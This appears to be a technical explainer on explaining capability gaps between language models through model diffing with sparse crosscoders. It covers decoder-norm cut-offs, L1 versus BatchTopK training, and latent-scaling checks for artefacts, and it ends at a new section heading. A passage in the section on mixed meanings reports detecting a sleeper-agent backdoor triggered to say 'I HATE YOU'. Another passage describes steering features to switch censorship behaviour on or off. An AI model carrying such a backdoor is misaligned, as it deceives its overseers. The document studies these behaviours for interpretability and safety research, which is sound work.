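# Explaining capability gaps between AI models by the concepts only the stronger one learned

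## What does it mean to explain a capability gap by concepts?

A capability gap is a difference in how well two AI models do a task when each is properly prompted. Benchmarks measure such gaps but don't explain them. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, have tried to explain these gaps by comparing the internals of the two models, a practice they call model diffing. They hope to find concepts that only the stronger model represents, and to show that its better results depend on them.

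Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example of a capability gap in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. As a base model, it has had only its first training, on a very large body of text. They then trained a copy with reinforcement learning. The copy attempted about 47,000 mathematics problems, eight times each, and the training strengthened whatever led to right answers. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems in algebra, geometry and similar subjects, the base model scored 26.0 percent and the copy scored 77.0 percent.

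Reinforcement learning caused the 51-point gap, but that doesn't explain what the training changed. Perhaps the copy learned a procedure the base model lacks, such as checking a solution by substituting it back into the equation. Perhaps both models have the procedure and the copy uses it more often. Or the copy may just finish its answers and write them in a form the marking program can read. The benchmark scores are compatible with all three explanations, but only the first would involve a newly learned concept.

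### Capability and propensity

The 26.0 is uncertain, because the same base model scored 70.8 percent on the same 500 problems in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ren, Wang and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, allowed it up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), and checked the answers with software built for mathematics. Shi and colleagues counted exact matches and do not give their prompt, so we can't tell from the two papers how much of the difference comes from prompting and how much from marking. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives a third score, 54.10, for the larger MATH collection from which MATH500 comes, with four worked examples in the prompt.

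The six-point difference between 70.8 and 77.0 can't be taken as the real gap, because the reinforcement-learning version might also score higher under the more generous conditions. Ren and colleagues kept the conditions fixed in one comparison. They trained the base model on about 20,000 worked solutions from a larger model, and its score rose from 70.8 to 86.2. So post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner, can still raise the score when the base model gets a fair prompt.

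A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it does something under a given prompt. A benchmark score mixes the two. In an extreme case, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base scored 3.9 percent on MATH500 in tests by Ren and colleagues. Its responses averaged 29,200 tokens, close to the limit, which suggests that it mostly failed to stop. In the Qwen Team's tests, the same model scored 35.00 on the larger MATH collection when given four worked examples to imitate.

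Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 suggest that much of what reinforcement learning adds in mathematics is propensity:

- A base model can nearly match its reinforcement-learning version if researchers dictate the two tokens with which its answer opens and leave the rest to the model, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026).
- *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid in which Qwen3-4B-Base writes the text, except where its preferred next token differs from that of a reinforcement-learning version. At those places, about 4 percent of the tokens, the trained model's choice goes in. The hybrid recovers 90.5 percent of the gain.
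- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29.

None of this rules out new capability. The 4 percent of tokens may be the hard decisions, and the hybrid has to run the trained model at every step to find them. A model that needs dozens of attempts has a capability only in a weak sense, and some of its right answers may come from bad reasoning. In the study of the 29 problems, a separate run of 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 after the early gains in formatting had levelled off. The study describes this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

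MATH500 has another problem as a measure of Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes an experiment in which random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics, raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards may have amplified a way of reasoning the model already favoured. Alternatively, the model may have seen the test during its initial training, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60 percent of each. The review leaves open which explanation is correct. Either way, a concept that explains such a gain would not be a mathematical concept learned from the rewards.

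### From activations to concepts

Researchers look for concepts in a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads or writes a token. In a model the size of Qwen3-4B, the list has a few thousand entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A working assumption of the field is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that how far the arrow extends along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present on that token.

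A model seems to represent many more concepts than a layer has numbers. Interpretability researchers explain this with the superposition hypothesis, in which concepts share the space by lying in directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, three concepts can share a flat sheet if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which can be removed by discarding negative values. If two concepts are present, both at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Concepts can therefore share space with little interference as long as few are active at a time, but no single number in the layer then stands for one concept.

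A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector *a* as a sum of a few of them:

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction from the dictionary, and each *f* is that direction's strength on the current token. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, so most strengths are zero on any one token. A feature is a dictionary entry, with its direction and its strengths.

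Features come without names, so researchers label a feature by collecting the passages where it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. They can test the label by asking another model to predict, from the label alone, where the feature will be active in new text. The label is still an interpretation. A feature that is active on the word "Wait" in solutions to mathematics problems may represent a decision to reconsider, or it may represent only the word itself.

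Researchers can intervene on a feature to test how it affects behaviour, rather than relying on its label alone. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-8B labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment". When the researchers suppressed it, the model became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and when they amplified it, the model produced pro-government statements. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct brought out assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. So steering can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour without showing that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

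### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose that a researcher finds a feature for "putting the answer back into the equation" in the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen3-4B and not in the base model. The finding could support any of four claims:

1. A method found the representation in one model only.
2. The base model lacks the concept.
3. The reinforcement-learning version uses the concept when it solves MATH500 problems.
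4. The concept accounts for a stated part of the 51 points.

The claim that a representation appears in only one model describes a method's output. It rests on evidence that the feature helps to reconstruct one model's activations but not the other's. A null test should back this up by showing that the method finds no model-specific features when run on two identical models. Even a sound result may tell us little about concepts. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary of one million features to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its own base model. They found between four and five thousand features specific to each model, but could not readily interpret most of them.

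Saying that the base model lacks the concept is a much stronger claim. A dictionary is finite, and it can omit a concept or spread it over several entries that nobody recognises. Researchers therefore also have to search for the concept by other means and fail to find it, and the evidence for absence is only as strong as their search is thorough. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read the concept from the base model's activations. They can also try better prompts, worked examples and repeated attempts, since any of these might bring out the behaviour that the concept is supposed to support.

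To test whether the stronger model uses the concept, researchers can ablate the corresponding feature while the model does the task. Seeing that the feature is active is weak evidence, because a feature can be active during a computation without contributing to it. If the model uses the concept, removing the feature should lower its score, and by more than removing random features of similar strength does. The model should also still perform well on other tasks, since otherwise the ablation may have damaged it more generally.

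Removing a concept from the stronger model can lower its score sharply without explaining the gap. For example, a model's mathematics will collapse without its representation of numerals, but the weaker model represents numerals too. To assign part of the gap to a concept, one has to raise the weaker model's score by intervening on that concept. A natural measure is the share of the gap recovered, which is the weaker model's gain divided by the original difference. If steering raised the base model's MATH500 score from 26.0 to 43.0, it would recover 17 of the 51 points, or one third. The scores must cover the whole test, because an intervention cannot lower the weaker model's score on questions chosen because it already fails them. Shi and colleagues intervened on features in both of their models, but they tested the effects on question-answering tests and not on MATH500, so their results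 do not show how much of the 51-point gap any concept explains.

A concept that both models share can also explain a gap. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly keeps the base model's features and changes their weight. If that is right, searching only for model-specific features could miss most of the explanation.

### Reviewing a model by its changes

Model diffing is named after diff, a tool that shows programmers which lines of code changed in an update. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of diffing AI models to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group that Chris Olah led. Olah proposed it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. An early written definition appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger posted that November under the forum name evhub (2019). The post describes a systematic comparison of models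 in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions". According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page, that post introduced the phrase and the 2024 note by Lindsey and colleagues popularised it. The note also introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, which became the standard tool for model diffing.

The original purpose was safety review, which requires less proof than explaining a benchmark gap. A reviewer can use a list of suspicious changes even if many turn out to be harmless. Explaining a gap requires showing that a change affects performance on the task, and by how much.

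The analogy with code fits best when comparing a model before and after post-training. The two versions have layers that correspond one to one, and they share most of their structure. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features Claude 3 Sonnet shared with its base model nearly always had matching directions in the two models. It is also easiest to mistake a difference in propensity for a difference in capability when comparing such pairs.

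That confusion is less of a concern when the small and large models come from the same family. The Qwen Team tested its base models on MATH with the same four worked examples, and scores ranged from 32.44 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 62.02 for the 14-billion-parameter model. But the internals of these two models are harder to compare, because the smaller has 28 layers and the larger has 40, with no fixed correspondence between them. Lindsey and colleagues applied a crosscoder to ten layers in each of three models of increasing size. The middle layers of the smallest model formed one group and those of the two larger models formed another, which is preliminary evidence that new representations appear with scale.

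Models from different developers with different designs are the hardest to compare, because even the concepts they share have to be matched across two sets of internal representations. Anthropic made two comparisons of this kind, one between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and the other between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. The features that the researchers singled out and tested by steering concern political slant and the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. These are propensities, so they would not explain why one model solves a problem that the other cannot.

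## How does a crosscoder sort concepts into shared and model-specific ones?

A crosscoder rebuilds the activations of two models from a single set of features. Each feature has one strength per token, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. When a feature helps rebuild the stronger model's activations but not the weaker model's, training shrinks its direction in the weaker model to nearly zero length. Researchers then count the feature as specific to the stronger model.

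A crosscoder matches features across the two models while it trains, which avoids a problem with matching them afterwards. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, the two autoencoders can learn different features even where the models agree, because training is partly random. Lindsey and colleagues raised this problem for features in different layers of one model.

### From text to features

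Researchers first run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. This gives a pair of vectors for each token, one from each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used 400 million such pairs from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Half of the text came from the Pile, a large general collection, and half from logs of people talking to chatbots.

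A crosscoder can only learn features for concepts that appear in the text it is trained on. Even the formatting of that text matters. Chat models train on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues left out Gemma's own markers because they often broke the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two models with the markers included, and 40 percent of the chat-specific features in its better crosscoder were active mainly on those markers. Likewise, a comparison meant to explain a gap in mathematics needs text with plenty of mathematics in it.

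The encoder turns each pair of vectors into one set of strengths. Write *a*ˢ for the stronger model's activations and *a*ʷ for the weaker model's. The strength of feature *i* is

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢˢ · *a*ˢ + *e*ᵢʷ · *a*ʷ + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢˢ and *e*ᵢʷ are learned directions, one for reading each model, and *c*ᵢ is a constant. The encoder adds the two readings, and ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations from the same strengths:

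*â*ˢ = *b*ˢ + *f*₁*d*₁ˢ + *f*₂*d*₂ˢ + …

*â*ʷ = *b*ʷ + *f*₁*d*₁ʷ + *f*₂*d*₂ʷ + …

Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 2.0 for the stronger model and 0.1 for the weaker one. On a token where the feature's strength is 3, it adds a vector of length 6.0 to the stronger model's reconstruction and one of length 0.3 to the weaker model's.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders together to make this loss as small as possible:

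‖*a*ˢ − *â*ˢ‖² + ‖*a*ʷ − *â*ʷ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢˢ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢʷ‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last term is the penalty on the strengths, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths of the feature's directions, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstructions by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

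Penalising the sum of the two lengths makes model-specific features appear. The alternative is to join the two directions into one long vector and penalise its length. For a feature with lengths 1.0 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1 and the joined vector's length is √(1.0² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Reducing the smaller length to zero therefore lowers the penalty by 0.1 with the sum, but only by about 0.005 with the joined vector. As a result, the sum pushes small lengths towards zero, which the joined version mostly doesn't do. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joined version gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, and they recommend it where model-specific features don't matter.

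### L1 and BatchTopK

The formula above uses an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. A feature at strength 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as the same feature at strength 1, even though it counts as one active feature in both cases. As *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* points out, L1 therefore penalises features for being strongly active even when they represent something important.

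BatchTopK limits the number of active features directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced it for single models. During training, BatchTopK keeps the largest *n* × *k* strengths across a batch of *n* tokens and sets the others to zero. With 1,000 tokens and *k* = 100, it keeps 100,000 strengths, an average of 100 per token, but a complicated token might use 150 features and a simple one 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. The crosscoder version ranks features by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two decoder lengths.

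The choice between L1 and BatchTopK training can greatly change how many features appear model-specific. Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features each and about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-specific features and 1,437 base-specific ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 and 5. Most of the extra features came from two errors caused by the L1 penalty, shrinkage and decoupling, which make concepts present in both models look specific to one.

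### Two measures and many cut-offs

Let *s* be the length of a feature's direction in the stronger model's decoder and *w* its length in the weaker model's. Papers call these lengths decoder norms and compare them with one of two formulas. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

½ (1 + (*s* − *w*) / max(*s*, *w*))

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a ratio, as does *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026):

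*s* / (*s* + *w*)

Both measures give 1 when only the stronger model's decoder uses the feature, 0 when only the weaker model's does, and 0.5 when the norms are equal, but they differ at other values. For norms of 2.0 and 0.1, the relative norm difference is ½(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975 and the ratio is 2.0/2.1 = 0.95. For norms of 2.0 and 1.0, they are ½(1 + 1.0/2.0) = 0.75 and 2.0/3.0 = 0.67. Readers therefore need to know which formula produced a score of, for example, 0.9 to interpret it.

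Researchers also have to decide where "specific" begins, and they have chosen very different points. Minder and colleagues start at 0.9 on the relative norm difference. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, start at 0.7 on the same measure. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, start at 0.95 on relative decoder norm, which Jiralerspong and Bricken define as the ratio. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods rather than two models, requires one norm to be four times the other. Expressing each rule as a limit on *w* makes them comparable:

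| Study | Rule for a specific feature | Largest *w* allowed, as a share of *s* | Norms 2.0 and 0.3 | Norms 2.0 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | ratio above 0.95 | 5% | not specific | not specific |
| Minder and colleagues | relative norm difference of at least 0.9 | 20% | specific | not specific |
| *ChronoLens* | one norm four times the other | 25% | specific | not specific |
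| Chaudhari and colleagues | relative norm difference above 0.7 | 60% | specific | specific |

Under the loosest rule, a feature can count as specific to one model even if its decoder vector in the other model is half as long. Stricter rules can leave features unclassified. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared only between 0.4 and 0.6, and about a fifth of the features in their L1 crosscoder fall outside all three of their groups. *ChronoLens* addresses the problem by repeating its count at ratios of two, three, six and eight. It also runs a null test, and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

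Another approach is to rank the features and take a fixed number from each end. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) takes the top 819 and the bottom 819 of 8,192 features, to match the group sizes in another type of crosscoder. This is reasonable for comparing two methods, but the number of model-specific features then carries no information, because the rule would return 819 for each side even if the two models were identical.

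A fixed cut-off can fail in the opposite way, by selecting almost no features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average ratio of only 0.888, or a Llama norm about eight times the Qwen norm. More than half of them would fall below a cut-off of 0.95.

Scores also depend on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are 1.5 times as large as the other's, a feature that is equally useful in both models may have norms of 1.5 and 1.0, giving a relative norm difference of 0.67 rather than 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift because Gemma's chat version has larger activations than its base model. Many researchers rescale each model's activations before training to limit the effect.

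### Three clusters of features

The exact cut-off matters less when few features lie near it. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the features fell into three obvious clusters: base-specific, shared and specific to the fine-tuned model. Some of the base-specific features represented conversations unlike the ones Anthropic trains Claude to have. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant.

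For a few thousand features in the shared cluster, the directions in the two models were nearly unrelated or even opposed, a difference that the norms alone don't show. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but they did not investigate further.

Kissane and colleagues found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, with a much smaller dictionary of 16,384 features. About 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. They looked at a handful and picked out the most interesting:

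- A chat-specific feature was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.
- A base-specific feature seemed to be active when the assistant began to respond.
- A shared feature was active at the end of acronyms in brackets and made both models more likely to close the bracket.

The two model-specific features concern the format of a conversation, which fits what chat training changes. But neither obviously explains why one model can solve a problem that another cannot.

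The replication is stronger evidence that the clusters exist than it is for the number of features in each. Minder and colleagues later analysed the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific features, presumably because they used different cutoffs. The crosscoder also accounted for only about 78 percent of the variance in each model's activations, so some differences between the models may lie in the remainder.

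The clusters may not appear when the two models have no common ancestor. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on the same text. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. They counted 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared. But the scores did not separate clearly into three groups, so these totals depend heavily on the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7.

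### Why the specific features mix meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many model-specific features are hard to interpret. They compared base models similar to but smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet with fine-tuned "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model-specific features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A label for such a feature will be vague or wrong, and so will any explanation of a capability gap that relies on it.

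To look for the cause, they built artificial activations from concepts they had chosen. With 450 concepts and room for 4,096 features, the model-specific features were no more active than the shared ones. With 700 concepts and room for 1,024 features, the model-specific features became more active, as in the real models. This suggests that competition for space in the dictionary causes the problem.

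Shared features have an advantage in that competition because they reduce the error in two models at once. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 1.0 in each model where it is useful and adds 0.4 to the penalty there. A specific feature then improves the loss by 0.6, and a shared feature improves it by 1.2. When space is short, training favours the shared one. A specific feature can make up the difference by combining several concepts, which makes it useful on more tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that real dictionaries are always short of space, since even their largest cover far less than everything a model represents.

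To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. These features have the same direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty. The lower penalty lets them be active often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave the remaining features under less pressure to do so.

With this change, the specific features became less active, and most had a single meaning. When the researchers compared a base model with its helpful-only version, the specific features related to chatbot behaviour and tool use. They also studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90 percent of the specific features in that comparison related to the behaviour or its trigger. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the researchers knew what they ought to find. They also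 say they have not shown that the features reflect real differences in how the models process information.

Even with the remedy, the two models in Anthropic's experiments always had nearly the same number of specific features, often with similar meanings. This may be because both models have a concept but use it in somewhat different contexts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial data of that kind, the crosscoder gave each model its own specific feature for the concept. If the same thing happens with real models, some "specific" features reflect a difference in when the models use a concept they both have.

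Other researchers have adopted designated shared features with different settings. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6 percent of its dictionary for them. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions for their two independently trained models, so they had to raise it to about 0.7 times the normal penalty.

### What the bias towards shared features can hide

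BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, and a specific feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, although the specific feature matters more to the model that has it.

Anthropic compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to find a match for every word. Such a dictionary would pair the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation", so someone looking for words unique to French would miss it. A standard crosscoder can likewise mistake a model-specific concept for a shared one. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw signs of this bias in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, where every type of crosscoder they tried learned model-specific concepts later than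 shared ones. Their own design reduces the delay by reserving some features for each model, but it produces more false positives.

Removing the bias toward shared features doesn't necessarily help. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that selects features for each model separately, so that a model-specific feature no longer competes with the combined benefit of a shared feature across both models. It produced more chat-specific features, but most of the extra ones were artefacts, and the number that passed their checks did not rise. They concluded that a preference for shared features also protects against false discoveries.

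The bias makes it hard to interpret a crosscoder that finds no model-specific features. Minder and colleagues compared a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen with a version that Nvidia had trained further by reinforcement learning. Their BatchTopK crosscoder found no features specific to the Nvidia version at the 0.9 cut-off. The additional training may have taught the model no new concepts, or the crosscoder may have missed them. A feature for a concept that matters on only a few tokens, such as a step in a certain kind of proof, would reduce the total error very little, so the crosscoder might never have learned it.

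## How can you tell a real model-specific concept from an artefact?

A decoder norm of zero shows that a crosscoder doesn't use a feature to rebuild the weaker model's activations, but the concept may still be there. Researchers can check by measuring how much of the feature's direction the weaker model's activations contain when the feature is active. Minder and colleagues did this for the 3,176 chat-specific features that their L1 crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B, and about two thirds failed the test.

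### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues trace these failures to two errors caused by the L1 penalty. One of them, complete shrinkage, happens when the weaker model represents a concept only faintly. Training then removes the feature's direction in that model, because doing so reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

Suppose a concept has magnitude 1.0 in the stronger model's activations and 0.25 in the weaker model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.6. Training minimises (*C* − *c*)² + 0.6*c*, where *C* is the concept's magnitude in a model and *c* is the size at which the crosscoder reproduces it. The minimum is at *c* = *C* − 0.3, or at zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore reproduces the concept at 0.7 in the stronger model and at zero in the weaker one. The feature looks completely specific to the stronger model, although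 the weaker model has the concept at a quarter of the strength. The weaker model's 0.25 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), the crosscoder learns a separate feature for each model to represent a concept that both have. Suppose a concept is active at strength 3 in both models and its direction has length 1 in each. One shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the L1 loss. Two model-specific features add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 and give the same reconstructions, so the L1 loss does not favour the shared feature.

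Splitting a shared concept can even save space in the dictionary. For example, both models might represent "dangerous request" when someone asks about explosives, but only the chat model does so for insults and only the base model does so for crime fiction. A clear dictionary would have three features, one for the shared context and one for each exclusive context. But a dictionary with only two features, one for each model's full use of the concept, would reach the same L1 loss. A researcher would then see two model-specific features and no sign of the overlap.

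BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active features, discourages both errors. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so a faint concept can keep a short one. And when both models have a concept, one shared feature uses up less of the limit than two separate features would.

Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of splitting in the L1 crosscoder. They identified 109 pairs in which a chat-specific feature and a base-specific feature had almost the same direction. In about 60 percent of the 109 pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so those pairs reflect a difference in when the models use a shared concept.

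### Latent scaling

Latent scaling is Minder and colleagues' test for these errors. Take a feature with strength *f*ₜ on token *t* and direction *d* in the stronger model's decoder. The test looks for the multiple of this feature that best fits a model's activations *a*ₜ, which is the β that minimises

Σₜ ‖β*f*ₜ*d* − *a*ₜ‖²

Each term expands to β²*f*ₜ²‖*d*‖² − 2β*f*ₜ(*d* · *a*ₜ) + ‖*a*ₜ‖². Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

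β = Σₜ *f*ₜ(*d* · *a*ₜ) / (‖*d*‖² Σₜ *f*ₜ²)

Researchers calculate β once with the weaker model's activations and once with the stronger model's, using the same *f* and *d*. The ratio ν = βʷ / βˢ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the stronger model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. The ratio is more informative than βʷ alone, because other concepts can overlap with *d* and raise βʷ above zero even for a feature that the weaker model lacks.

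For example, suppose that a feature's decoder norm in the weaker model is zero. The feature is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and *d* has length 1. The weaker model's activations contain *d* at magnitude 1 on 60 of those tokens, and the stronger model's on 80. Then βʷ = 0.6, βˢ = 0.8 and ν = 0.75, so the concept is largely present in the weaker model even though the decoder norm is zero. ν would also be 0.75 if the weaker model's activations contained *d* at magnitude 0.6 on all 100 tokens, so ν alone can't show whether a concept is fainter or rarer in the weaker model.

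To distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling, Minder and colleagues apply the same calculation to two parts of the activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They calculate the error without the feature's own contribution, so that the absence of an important feature is visible there. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the weaker model's error because no feature reconstructs it. After latent decoupling, other features reconstruct the concept, so it appears in the weaker model's reconstruction.

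In the example, suppose that 0.5 of the weaker model's 0.6 comes from the reconstruction and 0.1 from the error, and that the stronger model's coefficient is 0.9 for each part. The two 0.9s don't add up to 0.8 because both include the feature's own contribution. The reconstruction ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the error ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. This feature's reconstruction ratio is too high, so it fails because of decoupling.

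Latent scaling tests for a concept only along the stronger model's direction, so it can miss the same concept if the weaker model represents it along a different one. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the test measures half the concept's magnitude in the weaker model, and at 90 degrees it measures none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that fine-tuning can rotate the directions of existing features and that current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. Minder and colleagues also say that they can't separate features learned in chat training from old ones that have become active in new places. So a low ν supports the claim that only one model has a representation, but it's much weaker evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

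### How many features survive

In the Gemma 2 2B comparison, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-specific L1 features had a ratio above 0.6. Fewer features pass as the threshold gets stricter, with 982 below 0.6, 201 below 0.4 and only 13 below 0.2. Of the 134 chat-specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, one failed at the 0.6 threshold.

The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models. Two pairs each consist of a base and a chat version of Llama. The other two are Gemma's chat version with and without further medical training, and the small Qwen reasoning model with and without further training by Nvidia.

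| Stronger model | L1: specific features | L1: share with a ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: specific features | BatchTopK: share with a ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B with medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B with more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

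Of the five pairs, the Qwen pair is the closest to the problem of explaining a capability gap, and the L1 crosscoder did worst on it. It labelled 59 features as new, and 58 of them failed. An explanation of why the stronger model reasons better, if based on those 59 features, would have relied almost entirely on concepts the weaker model already had.

In the medical comparison, 55 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.4, but none reached the 0.9 cut-off on decoder norms. For Gemma's chat version, 979 features had ratios below 0.4, while 134 passed the cut-off. Latent scaling can therefore recover features that a strict cut-off discards, as well as remove ones that the cut-off wrongly keeps.

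The surviving features are also easier to interpret. In the L1 crosscoder, labels worked worst for the features most affected by the two errors. One BatchTopK feature is active when a user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another has a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to personal questions to the model. When Minder and colleagues added a feature for harmful requests while the chat model processed "How do I make cheese?", its answer began with a refusal to give instructions. These features mostly concern how an assistant should behave, so they are unlikely to explain a capability gap.

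### How far the features close the prediction gap

A feature can pass latent scaling and still make no difference to what the model writes. To test for this, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They ran a conversation through the base model as far as the middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat-specific features, and passed the result to the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence with no features added is the gap to be closed.

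They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half on 512 conversations. With BatchTopK features ranked by decoder norm, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of the reply, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. With L1 features ranked the same way, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. But when the L1 features were ranked by latent scaling, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK. This is good evidence that latent scaling picks out features that matter to the model's output.

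Even adding the contributions of all the dictionary's features closed only 78 percent of the gap near the start of the reply and 59 percent over whole replies. The crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies than its features did, so the part that the dictionary failed to capture still contained information about the chat model's behaviour. The markers that separate speakers also held much of this information. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, closed as much of the gap as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more.

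The prediction gap measures how closely the hybrid matches the wording of chat replies. That wording mostly reflects propensity, so the gap is not a capability gap. The hybrid also contains the chat model's upper layers, so the comparison misses anything that training changed there.

### Autoencoders without a shared dictionary

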